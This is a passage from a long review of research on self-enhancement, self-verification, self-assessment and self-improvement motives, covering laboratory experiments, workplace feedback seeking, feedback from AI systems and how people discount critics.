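That conclusion is too simple, because both motives appear in both groups by Kwang and Swann's criterion. Among students who thought assertiveness was fixed, assertive students rated favourable feedback 3.86 points higher than unfavourable feedback, while unassertive students rated it 1.22 points lower, a difference of about 5.1. Among students who thought assertiveness was changeable, both assertive and unassertive students rated favourable feedback higher, by about 3.7 and 0.9 points respectively, a difference of about 2.7. Self-views therefore mattered roughly half as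 much in the changeable group, but still a good deal. The average preference for favourable feedback was larger in that group, at about 2.3 points compared with 1.3.

Dauenheimer and colleagues had predicted this shift, reasoning that people who can change can treat a failure as temporary. That explains why criticism hurts them less, but not why they would think it inaccurate, since they still have the weakness now, even if it is temporary. Perhaps people who expect to change are also less sure what they are like now, which would make an unexpected compliment easier to believe. The researchers did not measure certainty, so they could not test this explanation.

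The mood results suggest that people self-enhance less on traits they believe they can modify, but the accuracy ratings show the opposite. The mood gap between praise and criticism was 1.10 points for a changeable trait and 1.80 for a fixed one. Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007) cite the experiment as support for the first pattern, which is misleading without the accuracy ratings.

### Importance raises the stakes

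Bad news about an important trait hurts more, but a mistaken belief about it also does more damage. Importance could therefore strengthen any of the motives. In Dunning's experiment, people favored self-enhancement when the ability was important to them, provided they also thought it was fixed.

*Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?* (Swann and Pelham, 2002) describes a field study of self-verification among college roommates. Only participants who were certain of their self-views, or considered them important, preferred roommates who confirmed those views.

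The two findings may differ because of what people already believed about themselves. Few people have a settled opinion of their integrative orientation, so Dunning's participants had little to verify. The roommates already had opinions of themselves, and the people they lived with agreed or disagreed with those opinions. Importance may strengthen whichever motive is already active, although neither study tested that directly.

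### Certainty

People who are sure of a self-view rely on it, so they have more reason to defend it. People who are unsure, like the officer cadets in Trope and Ben-Yair's experiment, have more to learn from a test.

Doubting praise is only weak evidence of self-verification, since a woman who is sure she sings badly has good reason to doubt a stranger who praises her voice. Seeking confirmation that she sings badly would be stronger evidence, because she has little left to learn about her singing. The roommate study is therefore better evidence than a rating of accuracy would be, though the participants may have preferred roommates who agreed with them because those roommates seemed perceptive.

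Swann and colleagues cite five works from 1972 to 1989 for their claim that certainty strengthens self-verification. Four are by Swann and his collaborators, and one of those was apparently an early version of the roommate study.

Their experiment with the supposed computer analysis offers some indirect support. The 20 women who had rated their worst attribute clearly low and their best clearly high asked for more criticism than praise about the worst one. All 42 women together averaged one favourable and one unfavourable question about it, so the other 22 must have averaged about 1.2 favourable and 0.8 unfavourable. Some of those 22 did not think badly of even their worst attribute, so praise for it would not have contradicted their self-view. Swann and colleagues note that people with extreme self-views tend to be more certain of them, but an extremely negative self-view also conflicts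 more with praise, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

The 1987 experiment with the one-way mirror is evidence against a general effect of certainty. Swann and colleagues measured how certain the students were of their self-views and found that certainty made no difference to their beliefs or moods after the feedback. They had recruited only students with very high or very low social self-esteem, who may nearly all have been fairly certain. The students were also reacting to feedback the experimenter gave them, and certainty may matter more when people decide what feedback to look for. Either could explain the null result, but nobody had predicted it.

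### Choosing the topic

People can often avoid the conflict between praise and confirmation by asking about something they are good at. The women in the computer-analysis experiment, even those with low self-esteem, did so when they could choose the topic. Among the 20 with clear strengths and weaknesses, the preferences for criticism of their worst attribute (p = .056) and for praise of their best (p = .055) both narrowly missed significance, but they differed significantly from each other.

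Swann and colleagues repeated the study with 48 pairs of first-year students who shared rooms, to see whether people would be as willing to ask for criticism from someone they had to live with. The students believed that their roommates would answer the questions. The pattern was the same, but the more a student asked for unfavourable feedback, the less the roommate wanted to go on sharing with them. Asking for criticism may have put the roommates off, or students who were already getting on badly may have asked for more of it.

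In a third study, groups of four students introduced themselves to one another. Each student then received three invented evaluations, supposedly from the other group members. One praised the student's best attribute and one criticised their worst, both matching the student's own ratings exactly. The third praised the student's worst attribute as highly as the first had praised the best, contradicting what the student believed. The 26 participants then said whom they would rather meet.

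| Choice between two evaluators | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Praised best attribute, or criticised worst | 22 of 26 |
| Praised best attribute, or praised worst | 22 of 26 |
| Criticised worst attribute, or praised worst | 16 of 26 |

When both evaluations matched the students' self-views, most students chose the favourable one, as self-enhancement predicts. When both were equally favourable, most chose the one that matched, as self-verification predicts. Only the choice between criticism and praise of their worst attribute set the two motives against each other, and its result is weak. The students split 16 to 10, and 26 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The students' ratings of how strongly they preferred each evaluator give slightly better evidence (p = .069).

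The choice of attributes may also have made criticism easier to accept. In all three studies, at least 77% of participants named sport or the arts as their worst attribute, while sociability and intelligence were common choices for the best. A student who cares much more about her intelligence than her drawing may be willing to hear that she draws badly and still want feedback on her intelligence. Swann and colleagues found no sign in the third study that feedback choices depended on which attributes people had named, but 26 participants are too few to rule out such an effect.

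People cannot always limit feedback to their strengths outside the laboratory. Swann and colleagues point out that almost everyone forms an opinion of how likeable or dominant their companions are, whether or not anyone asks. In other work, they found that friends who thought badly of someone on one quality tended to think less of them overall. Someone with many negative self-views may therefore be unable to find a friend who confirms only her strengths, and may have to choose between friends who think well of her overall and friends who think badly of her.

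### One writer, three questions

| Condition | Motive it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trait seems changeable | Self-assessment when choosing tests, but more self-enhancement when judging accuracy | Moderate for choices, where Dunning and Dauenheimer and colleagues agree; weaker for accuracy, with one experiment |
| The trait seems fixed | Self-verification when judging accuracy; self-enhancement when seeking information about an important trait | Mixed, since students who thought their assertiveness was fixed had no clear preference between tests |
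| The trait is important | Self-enhancement or self-verification, depending on the situation | Weak as a guide to which motive will win |
| The self-view is certain | Self-verification | Moderate for choosing people or feedback, but no effect in the 1987 experiment |
| The self-view is uncertain | Self-assessment | Moderate, mainly from the cadets |
| The person can choose the topic | Self-enhancement | Fairly good, with the same pattern in three small studies |
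| The topic is a clear weakness | Self-verification | Suggestive, with small samples and borderline results |

Having little time to think, or facing a critic who may reject them, also pushes people towards self-enhancement.

Suppose a novelist asks a friend about the first draft of her book. She can still rewrite it and does not yet know how good it is, so she has two reasons to want an honest answer. Once the book is published, criticism can no longer improve it. If she can choose the topic then, she will probably ask about the dialogue, which she is proud of. But if her friend brings up the plot, and the novelist has always believed that she is bad at plots, she may trust "it drags in the middle" more than "it was gripping". These predictions go slightly beyond the evidence, because the experiments concerned people's traits rather than their work. The novelist can also still improve her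 skill after publication, so if she is planning another novel, she may still want the truth about this one.

How she will approach feedback about her intelligence is harder to predict. If she considers intelligence important and fixed, Dunning's results suggest she will look mainly for good news. If she has long been convinced that she is not very bright, she may find a low test score believable, though it will hurt. If she has no idea how intelligent she is, the cadets' choices suggest she will want to take the test. A person can easily be unsure about a trait she considers important and fixed, in which case the findings on modifiability and certainty lead to different predictions.

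## Is the wish to improve a separate motive, and how do the motives fit together?

A person who wants to hear about a fault she can fix may be acting on a separate motive, self-improvement. But improving might only be a slower way for her to learn the truth about herself or come to think well of herself.

### Advice that reveals little about ability

A teacher might tell an amateur violinist that her bow drifts towards the fingerboard. The remark does not flatter her, and since she had no opinion about her bowing, it does not confirm one. It also tells her little about how good she is. If 75% of weaker amateurs and 70% of stronger ones have the same fault (invented figures), hearing about it should lower her estimate of the chance that she is one of the stronger ones only from 50% to about 48%. She would learn far more about her ability from an audition mark, but not what to practise, so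 if she wants to improve, she should prefer the teacher's remark.

The remark is still diagnostic of her bowing, so someone curious about every detail of her playing would want it too. But that person would be just as interested in whether her fingers are too short, which she cannot change.

Sedikides and Hepper (2009), in *Self-Improvement*, define improvement-oriented feedback more broadly, adding comparisons with people who do better and news of one's own progress to advice and constructive criticism. News of progress is hard to tell apart from praise. In one experiment they describe, people took four tests. Some scored in the 92nd, 90th, 91st and 92nd percentiles, and became less satisfied as they went on. Others rose from the 59th percentile through the 68th and 81st to the 92nd, and became more satisfied. People evidently enjoy progress, but the second group's results were also becoming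 more favourable, and nobody had to choose between favourable and useful feedback.

### What people say helps them improve

One way to look for a separate motive is to ask people what prompts it and what satisfies it, as Taylor, Neter and Wayment (1995) did with young adults in *Self-evaluation processes*. Sedikides and Hepper report that participants said past threats and failures were likely to make them want to improve. Participants thought that feedback about the people they might become, and comparisons with people who were doing better, were useful for improving.

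A companion study makes it harder to infer a motive from the information someone prefers. Wayment and Taylor (1995), in *Self‐Evaluation Processes*, asked people how often they used eight types of information about their academic and social lives, and how useful each was for accuracy, self-enhancement and self-improvement. People rated information about their personal standards as the most useful for all three. A student who checks her essay against her own standards might therefore be trying to judge it accurately, feel proud of it or improve it.

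Both studies recorded people's opinions about what helps them. Those opinions may be right, but experiments in which people choose feedback are better evidence of what they want.

### Choosing to hear about weaknesses

In experiments published in 2003, Trope, Gervey and Bolger offered people feedback on either their social strengths or their social weaknesses. When participants believed they could change their social ability, those who thought it was low were more interested in hearing about their weaknesses than those who thought it was high. The same happened when participants believed they could control how their ability showed in their behaviour.

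Self-improvement explains the result directly. Self-verification does not easily explain why control should matter, since people with negative self-views could have confirmed those views whether or not they could change. Self-assessment also has some difficulty, because a permanent weakness is as much a fact as a temporary one.

People also seem readier to hear about their weaknesses when they feel good. Trope and Neter found in 1994 that people who had just succeeded on a test chose feedback on their weaknesses, while those who had just failed chose feedback on their strengths. A good or bad mood had the same effect, although a mood carries no information about ability. This counts against the explanation that the people who succeeded had already heard about their strengths and had more to learn about their weaknesses.

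In a 2005 experiment by Kumashiro and Sedikides, participants took an intelligence test, wrote about a relationship and then received a bad result. Those who had written about a close, positive relationship were more interested in further feedback on their intellectual shortcomings than those who had written about other relationships. Raghunathan and Trope found something similar in 2002 with an essay on the benefits and risks of caffeine. Heavy caffeine users in a good mood formed stronger intentions to cut down than those in a bad or neutral mood. This experiment is especially relevant because the participants not only accepted bad news but also said they would act on it.

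Thinking about improvement can also change what people remember. In the experiments with feedback about oneself and about Chris, participants tended to forget serious criticism of themselves. In 2009, Green, Sedikides and two colleagues first gave some participants scrambled sentences containing words such as "improved" and "aspirations". These participants then remembered threatening feedback about themselves as well as they remembered flattering feedback. This suggests that self-improvement can counteract self-protection, but it does not show that participants wanted to use the criticism.

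### Feeling good by a longer route

Sedikides and Strube proposed in 1997 that self-enhancement is people's overall aim, and that the other motives often serve it. Their model describes a "self-concept enhancing tactician" who pursues a positive self-view both directly, which they called candid self-enhancement, and tactically, through the other motives.

For the violinist, the steps might be as follows:

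1. She wants to think well of herself as a musician. The direct way is to play for an admiring friend, or to compare herself with a beginner.
2. After she fails an audition, the friend's praise is no longer convincing. It would also leave her unprepared for the next audition.
3. She therefore asks the jury what went wrong, which is self-assessment, and spends a year correcting it, which is self-improvement.
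4. She passes the next audition and has better grounds for thinking well of herself.

Self-verification can serve the same aim without the delay. If she already believes she has a beautiful tone, she feels good as soon as someone confirms it. Self-assessment can also make her feel good at once if she expects the truth to be flattering.

Some evidence supports the idea that people assess themselves first and improve second. Strube and Yost followed students through a course in 1993. Among those who did badly in the first exam, only students with a strong general interest in accurate information about themselves did better in the second. But people can also improve without seeing themselves accurately. In a 2006 study by Jenny Kurman, students took a geometry test that included unsolvable problems, and learned that they had done badly. Those who had most overestimated how well they would do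 practised more before a second test a week later, and the extra practice predicted better scores. Self-enhancement may therefore lead to improvement by making people persistent, without any self-assessment in between.

### Could the model be refuted?

The experiments on social ability fit the idea that people seek criticism in order to feel better later. But someone who wanted to improve for its own sake would also lose interest in faults she could not fix, so a preference for criticism of fixable faults cannot show whether self-improvement serves self-enhancement.

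Gregg and colleagues describe a more promising test in *Dynamics of Identity*. If self-enhancement is a motive, satisfying it in one way should weaken the other behaviour it produces. For example, people who have written about values that matter to them are less defensive afterwards. If people seek criticism in order to feel good later, they should want it less when they already feel good, but Trope and Neter found that they wanted it more.

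Supporters of the model can reasonably reply that criticism hurts now and helps later, so people may need to feel good already before they can tolerate it. Sedikides and Hepper interpret success, good moods and close relationships in roughly this way, as resources that protect people from the threat. But if either less or more interest in criticism after success would support the model, these experiments cannot test it. To make the reply testable, supporters would have to say in advance when feeling good will satisfy the motive and when it will help people take a longer view.

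Researchers have used the model to make predictions of this kind about modesty, which looks like an exception to self-enhancement. In *Tactical self-enhancement in China*, Cai, Sedikides and colleagues (2011) predicted that modest Chinese people would report low self-esteem but show high self-esteem on implicit measures, which infer it from people's responses instead of asking them directly. They found this pattern in China. Among Americans, modesty also went with lower reported self-esteem but was unrelated to implicit self-esteem.

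The opposite result in China would have counted against the idea that modesty there is a tactic, so this part of the model is falsifiable. However, the supporting evidence depends on whether the implicit measures of self-esteem are valid. One common measure is how much people like the letters in their own names, and psychologists disagree about whether this liking reflects self-esteem or familiarity.

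A direct test would have to separate improving from feeling better about oneself. The violinist could choose between two orchestras. In one, she would become a much better player but would always be the weakest member and end up thinking less of her playing. In the other, she would not improve but would always be the best member and end up thinking more of it. If she knew this and chose the first, self-enhancement could not easily explain her choice, unless she took pride in belonging to the better orchestra. To separate improvement from assessment, an experimenter could let her choose between lessons without a mark and a mark without lessons. Sedikides and Hepper do not describe any experiment that offers either choice.

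### One master, or several motives in tension?

Kwang and Swann reject the idea of a master motive because neither self-enhancement nor self-verification dominated in their meta-analysis. This is evidence against the claim that self-enhancement always dominates, but weaker evidence against Sedikides and Strube, who allow other motives to dominate in the short run. A person might accept an unflattering belief today because it will help her think well of herself next year, and the pooled effects would not show this.

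Gregg and colleagues compare self-enhancement to an accelerator and self-assessment to a brake. People push their self-views upwards until the evidence stops them. For instance, students exaggerate past grades that they remember vaguely but not those they remember clearly, and people rate themselves less favourably if they will have to justify their ratings to someone. Distraction weakens the brake, so people claim more good traits and deny more bad ones.

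This account makes self-verification less necessary as an explanation. In one study that Gregg and colleagues describe, most people with negative self-views chose to read an unfavourable profile of their personality over a favourable one. They found the unfavourable profile more plausible, but said they would have preferred the favourable one to be true. Self-assessment can explain why they chose the profile they found more plausible, and self-enhancement can explain why they wished the other were true.

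Gregg and colleagues do not decide whether self-improvement is an aim in itself. They accept that people may assess themselves now in order to improve and feel good later, but add that growth may be rewarding in its own right. They also doubt that anyone can yet identify a master motive. They reject one candidate, the desire for the world to make sense, because failure hurts even when people expect it. The same reasoning could apply to self-enhancement, which is not the whole explanation if people still care about improving when it will not raise their opinion of themselves.

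Sedikides has since moved somewhat away from the 1997 model. In a later chapter, Sedikides and Gregg call self-assessment and self-enhancement the two most fundamental human motivations, and say that people want to be a certain way but that reason limits their conclusions.

### Asking people what they want

If self-improvement mainly served self-enhancement, people who especially like praise might also be especially keen to improve. In *Quantifying self-motives*, Gregg and colleagues measured each motive with two statements, one about what people like to hear about themselves and one about what they want to discover. In a sample of 251 students, average agreement on a 7-point scale was 5.66 for self-enhancement, 5.55 for self-assessment, 5.22 for self-verification and 5.04 for self-improvement. Combining three samples, with 426 students in all, they estimated how closely the motives were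 related:

| | Self-enhancement | Self-assessment | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | .02 | | |
| Self-verification | .37 | .27 | |
| Self-improvement | .01 | .58 | .11 |

Students who wanted to improve also tended to want the truth, but the correlation was .58, so the two wishes shared only about a third of their variation. A model with four separate motives also fitted the answers better than one that merged assessment with improvement, and enhancement with verification. These results are fairly good evidence that people distinguish self-improvement from self-assessment.

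The correlation of .01 between self-improvement and self-enhancement is a problem for the tactical model. Gregg and colleagues reply that people can self-enhance without improving and can have other reasons to improve, so the link may appear only in some situations. That is possible, but it also means that self-improvement does not generally depend on self-enhancement.

The wish to improve was also the least stable over two days. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two occasions was .60 for self-improvement and above .90 for the other three motives. If failure prompts people to improve, as Taylor and colleagues' participants said, the wish may come and go with events.

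The feedback people say they want in general only roughly predicts what they want on a particular occasion. When 96 of the students were offered feedback after the bridge-building task, their earlier answers about all four motives together explained 28% of the variation in how much they wanted to hear about their potential, but only 7% of the variation in how much they wanted praise. A general liking for praise predicted the wish for praise no better than a general wish to improve did. Even the later ratings were only stated wishes, because the students rated each summary separately and never had to give one up to get another.

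Wishes and choices differ most clearly for self-verification. In all three samples where Gregg and colleagues measured self-esteem, students with higher self-esteem expressed a stronger wish to have their self-views confirmed. Yet when Giesler, Josephs and Swann let people choose between personality summaries in 1996, 82% of depressed people and 64% of people with low self-esteem picked the unfavourable one.

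People might also misstate their wishes to make a good impression. Gregg and colleagues found little sign of this, since scores on a questionnaire about impression management were almost unrelated to any of the motives. But that questionnaire cannot detect people who are sincerely mistaken about what they want, and Guenther, Zhang and Sedikides (2023) note that people are often unaware of their own psychological states. A student may honestly say that she wants the truth about her essay and realize she was hoping for praise only when she reads the comments.

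## What feedback do people seek at work, where it has consequences?

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers offered people feedback and recorded which kind they chose. Employees often have to ask for feedback, and the manager they ask may also decide their pay or promotion. Susan Ashford and L. L. Cummings opened up this subject with *Feedback as an individual resource* (1983), which treated feedback as a resource that employees seek out instead of waiting for an annual appraisal.

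Employees can seek feedback by inquiry or by monitoring. Inquiry means asking someone directly, as when an employee asks her manager how her presentation went. Monitoring means drawing conclusions from cues, such as whether the manager invites her to present again. Asking may get her a clear answer, but it also shows that she is unsure of herself. She can monitor without revealing this, but she may misread the cues. For example, she may conclude that a manager who kept looking at his phone was bored, when he was waiting for a call.

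Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle, in *Reflections on the looking glass*, organised two decades of research on feedback seeking around three motives. The instrumental motive is to reach a goal, the ego motive is to protect one's self-regard, and the image motive is to protect or improve what others in the organisation think of one. An employee who has given a presentation may want to know how to do better next time, but also dread hearing that she was dull and worry that her manager will think her insecure for asking. These ego and image concerns mostly discourage her from asking.

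### Matching the two sets of motives

Anseel, Lievens and Levy (2007), in *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior*, reviewed 40 workplace studies and compared the instrumental, ego and image motives with the four motives from social psychology. They matched the instrumental motive to self-assessment and self-improvement, and the ego and image motives to self-enhancement. None of the studies had considered the fourth motive, self-verification.

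The image motive fits poorly under self-enhancement because it concerns what others think of the employee, not what she thinks of herself. She may be certain that her presentation was excellent but not ask about it, because asking might make her look needy. Or she may know that it was poor and be glad to read harsh comments at home, as long as her manager never learns that she needed them. Image concerns don't arise when someone privately asks herself whether she is unkind, because no one else sees her ask.

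Image concerns can also make people ask for feedback they do not need. Anseel and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Moss and others in which high-performing employees sought more positive feedback to make a good impression. An employee who asks for feedback on a success in front of her manager may already know the answer and want the manager to hear it.

Workplace researchers mostly measure how often people seek feedback, while social psychologists measure which feedback they prefer. Frequency alone doesn't reveal motive, because an employee who never asks might be protecting her self-regard or her reputation, or might think she is doing fine.

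### Asking in front of an audience

Northcraft and Ashford (1990), in *The preservation of self in everyday life*, had participants manage a portfolio of shares. In the public condition, participants had to hand in a coloured card in front of others to ask for feedback, which reduced requests only marginally. Participants who expected to do badly asked for less feedback than those who expected to do well, which fits the ego motive. Self-verification would predict the opposite if they had wanted their low expectations confirmed, though few of them can have had a settled view of themselves as investors.

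Ashford and Northcraft (1992), in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, suspected that handing in a card was too discreet and that managing shares meant too little to the participants. So they asked 67 undergraduates to play a manager answering ten office memos, most of them about employees. After each answer, a student could request written comments on the possible responses.

Some students worked alone in a cubicle. Others sat in a classroom between two observers. A large screen behind them showed everything on their computer except the comments, which came out of a printer for the student alone. The researchers told some of these students that the observers were judging what kind of person they were, and others that the observers were not evaluating them. They also told students different things about how often earlier participants had asked for comments. The table shows the average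 number of requests, out of a possible ten.

| What students heard about earlier participants | Private | Watched | Watched and evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rarely asked | 3.75 | 2.80 | 1.50 |
| Nothing | 7.60 | 5.20 | 3.95 |
| They usually asked | 7.88 | 6.40 | 5.51 |
| All students | 6.50 | 4.80 | 3.80 |

The observers could see the requests but not the comments, so a student could lose face only by asking. Students who were watched also said they were more nervous about asking, though no more anxious about the task itself. Both results suggest that people worry about what asking reveals. Students made fewer requests in front of observers even when they had heard that nearly everyone asked.

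The evidence that being evaluated matters more than merely being watched is weaker. With about 22 students in each condition, a difference of one request could easily be due to chance (t is roughly 1.4). Many students also seem not to have believed the researchers, since 46% of those supposedly not being evaluated thought the observers were judging their performance.

The students' fears may have been partly mistaken. In a second study, 312 members of a college's non-academic staff, all with supervisory duties, read a short story about a colleague called Bob who approached them after giving a presentation. When the story described Bob as an excellent performer, readers thought better of his character and potential if he asked for feedback. Strong performers may therefore be avoiding a question that would improve their image, although Bob was fictional and judging him had no consequences for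 the readers.

### What employees do in practice

*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) pooled 69 studies of feedback seeking in real or closely simulated workplaces. It included only studies of what people did, not what they said they would like to hear. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

| Related to seeking feedback | Studies | People | Correlation |
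|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking feedback is valuable | 8 | 1,517 | .44 |
| Thinking it is costly to seek | 10 | 1,512 | −.17 |
| Years in the organisation | 11 | 2,722 | −.19 |
| Learning goals (wanting to develop skills) | 10 | 4,462 | .14 |
| Performance goals (wanting to prove one's competence) | 7 | 1,577 | .20 |
| Self-esteem | 4 | 826 | .04 |
| Not knowing what the job requires | 9 | 1,546 | .00 |
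| Often receiving praise | 4 | 695 | .23 |
| Often receiving criticism | 3 | 556 | .26 |
| Job performance | 11 | 1,910 | .07 |

People who thought feedback was valuable sought it more, which supports the instrumental motive. But employees who wanted to prove their competence sought feedback at least as much as those who wanted to develop their skills, so frequent seeking is not a sure sign that someone wants to improve. Long-serving employees sought less feedback, perhaps because they needed it less or because their colleagues expected them to know their jobs.

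Employees who saw more drawbacks to seeking feedback asked for it less (−.25) but monitored for cues about as much as others did (−.01). Image concerns explain this well, because nobody notices an employee watching for cues. If employees were protecting their self-regard, they should have monitored less too, since a frown can hurt as much as a critical remark.

The correlation of .04 between self-esteem and feedback seeking is too close to zero to support the claim in the meta-analysis's summary that people with high self-esteem seek more feedback. Self-esteem may have more influence on what kind of feedback people seek than on how much. In 2003 experiments by Bernichon and others, described in a 2007 review by Anseel and colleagues, people with high self-esteem sought feedback that confirmed their view of a specific trait, even if it was negative. Those with low self-esteem sought positive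 feedback, even if it contradicted their view.

The correlation between criticism and feedback seeking could mean either that bad news makes employees want more feedback or that employees who ask more often hear more criticism. The text of the meta-analysis gives the correlation as .46, but that figure comes from a single study of inquiry. Temple University's *Seek and Ye Shall Find* summarises research on about 11,000 feedback exchanges in four organisations, in which employees who asked for feedback tended to receive lower scores and more detailed comments. Those employees were also more likely to ask again, even after a low score. The 2007 review, however, cites two studies in which people sought less feedback after negative ratings.

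The findings on uncertainty are the most surprising. Trope's cadets chose more questions about the ability they were less sure of, but employees who were unsure what their job required sought no more feedback than others. Employees who were unsure whether good work would be rewarded sought slightly less (−.12, from three studies). In 2007, Anseel and colleagues suggested that self-verification might explain findings like these, if people who are certain of a self-view seek feedback to confirm it. Frequent feedback seeking may also make people less uncertain. Uncertain employees may be particularly afraid of showing their uncertainty, which was not a concern for the cadets because their teachers would not see the results. The cadets were also unsure of the same ability that the test measured, whereas the workplace studies related general uncertainty about a job to feedback seeking of every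 kind.

The meta-analysis shows how often employees seek feedback, but not whether they prefer praise, criticism or advice. One of the few workplace studies of this preference, by Janssen and Prins, surveyed 170 medical residents at a Dutch university hospital. Residents who wanted to develop their competence sought more information that would help them improve and less that would flatter them. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent sought more flattering information.

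Anseel and colleagues proposed in 2007 that employees may turn to different people depending on their motive: coworkers for confirmation, supervisors for praise and mentors for help with improving. They thought formal appraisals might bring out self-enhancement, while informal conversations might bring out self-assessment and self-improvement. These were suggestions for future research, but they are plausible, because an appraisal can affect someone's pay and a chat with a mentor usually does not.

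### Asking an AI system in private

An employee can ask an AI system to assess her report without any of her colleagues finding out, so asking should pose less risk to her image. Reading that the report is muddled can still hurt her ego, even when the comment comes from an AI system. If so, people would probably ask an AI system more often than they ask a manager, but those who expect a bad verdict would still ask less than those who expect a good one.

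*Person- versus computer-mediated feedback* (Kluger and Adler, 1993) found that people were more likely to seek feedback from a computer than from another person. *The Effects of Information Technology and the Perceived Mood* (Ang, Cummings and colleagues, 1993) reported an experiment in which people asked for feedback more often when a computer generated it, or when a person gave it through a computer, than when they had to ask face to face. When a person gave the feedback through a computer, someone still knew they had asked, so some of the reluctance to ask face to face may come from the awkwardness of the encounter rather than from fear of lasting damage to one's reputation.

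No workplace or classroom experiment of 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether people seek more evaluations of their own work when they can ask an AI system privately. In the closest study, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 computer science students had two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and the other with an AI system. The same human tutor answered in both. In interviews, some students said they felt pressure to avoid mistakes or too many questions when they thought the tutor was human, while others said that belief made them work harder. The students' ratings of the two sessions did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Because the same person tutored both sessions, the pressure must have come mostly from what students believed about the tutor, but the evidence is a few people's accounts of themselves.

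Surveys suggest that image concerns matter to some students but are not the main reason they use AI. Henderson, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback*, found that students considered it less risky to seek feedback from AI than from teachers, though they trusted teachers more. Nearly half of the Australian students in this research used AI for feedback, according to de Mello Heredia in *Uni students are using AI to 'ask stupid questions'*. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 42% of physics students said they were more comfortable getting help from a language model than from teachers, but 38% disagreed, and convenience and deadlines seemed to be stronger reasons for using one. There is little comparable evidence from workplaces. Morse (2025) reported in *Fortune* that around 40% of employees in one survey relied more on ChatGPT than on their manager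 for answers to questions about work, but such questions need not involve evaluating the employee.

*Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026), a study of mothers who had moved from Facebook groups to AI systems, shows that anonymity does not remove the ego cost. One mother said that negative comments "can easily break me" even if she posted anonymously, and that she preferred an AI tool for its empathy as well as its privacy. Students in the Australian survey likewise valued AI feedback partly because it was less negative in tone, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (2025). A gentle or flattering AI system may therefore reduce the ego cost too. If so, greater use of AI would not show that people had become more willing to hear bad news.

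Concern about image also returns when other people can see how someone uses AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a field experiment with 450 freelancers hired to categorise images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Those who knew that an evaluator would see only their accuracy switched to the recommendation in 30.5% of cases. Those who knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and they were less accurate (76.4%, compared with 79.1%). Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong track records did not help.

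These workers were accepting advice about images rather than asking for an assessment of themselves, but each time they switched, they admitted that the AI system's answer might be better. They also had reason to worry about how this looked. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they penalised a worker slightly more for following three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate worker. Employees may be just as guarded with an AI system if they think their manager can read what they ask it.

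## Why do people dismiss an evaluator who criticises them?

An employee whose manager calls her report muddled can decide that he is a poor judge of writing, object that he read only the summary, demand examples before she accepts the point, or take her next report to someone else. Each response reduces the force of the criticism, and self-enhancement could lead her to any of them. But they may also be sensible, because managers sometimes misjudge reports, and an employee who usually writes well has some reason to doubt a manager who thinks she writes badly.

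### How people reduce the force of criticism

People often doubt the accuracy of an evaluator who criticises them. *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback* (Sicoly and Ross, 1977) describes an experiment in which 70 women were told that they had succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity. Each woman stated how much responsibility she accepted for the result. An observer working with the researchers then assigned her more or less responsibility than she had accepted. The women rated the observer as more accurate if the observer gave them extra credit for a success or took away some of the blame for a failure. The observer disagreed with every woman, so the women were not simply favouring someone who shared their stated view.

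Students who want to doubt a critic may also use a stereotype to do so. Macmillan's textbook figure *Self-esteem Threat and Gender Bias* shows Sinclair and Kunda's data on how students evaluate their instructors. Students who had done well rated male and female instructors equally, but students with lower grades rated the women as less competent than the men. If students had doubted women's competence all along, those with high grades should have rated the women lower too. However, grades were not randomly assigned, so students with low grades may have differed from the others in their attitudes to women.

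Another way to discount a bad result is to fault the test. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, that a new algorithm would decide who earned a qualification for better-paid work. In fact, each worker passed or failed at random. The workers then rated the process on a 7-point scale for how fair it was and whether it would make mistakes. Those who had failed rated it 1.04 points lower than those who had passed. Some workers had also seen figures showing that the algorithm made far more errors about some groups than others, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. Seeing these figures lowered ratings by about 0.4 points, less than half the effect of failing.

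Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people demand more evidence for bad news. They gave participants a test for TAA, an enzyme they had made up, according to Everyday Psych, and linked the result to a risk of pancreatic disorders. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that they were told might change colour. Half believed that an unchanged strip was bad news, and half believed it was good news. The strip never changed. Participants who took this as bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate. In another of their experiments, described by Decision Science News, people stopped looking at information about a student sooner if they disliked him. People therefore also need less evidence for welcome conclusions about others.

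Finally, people can avoid the critic. In *Shopping for Confirmation*, Green, Gino and Staats (2016) analysed three years of self- and peer evaluations and four years of data on who worked with whom among about 250 employees of a food processing company. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague the following year if that colleague had rated them lower than they rated themselves. If they could not drop the critic, they looked for new colleagues outside their usual circle. Those who did this performed worse over the next year, though employees whose work was already slipping might also have attracted more criticism.

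Green and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which 305 students wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. The students were told that a partner had read the story and rated it either two points higher or two points lower than they had. Before a later team quiz, 70.1% of students with a generous partner wanted that partner's advice, compared with 56.2% of those with a critical one. Green and colleagues call the higher rating "confirming", but it differed from the student's own rating as much as the lower one did, so the preference for the generous partner is evidence of self-enhancement rather than self-verification. A further experiment produced the same result when the confirming partner gave exactly the student's own rating. These findings need independent replication, particularly because Harvard revoked co-author Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research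 misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct.

### When doubting a critic is reasonable

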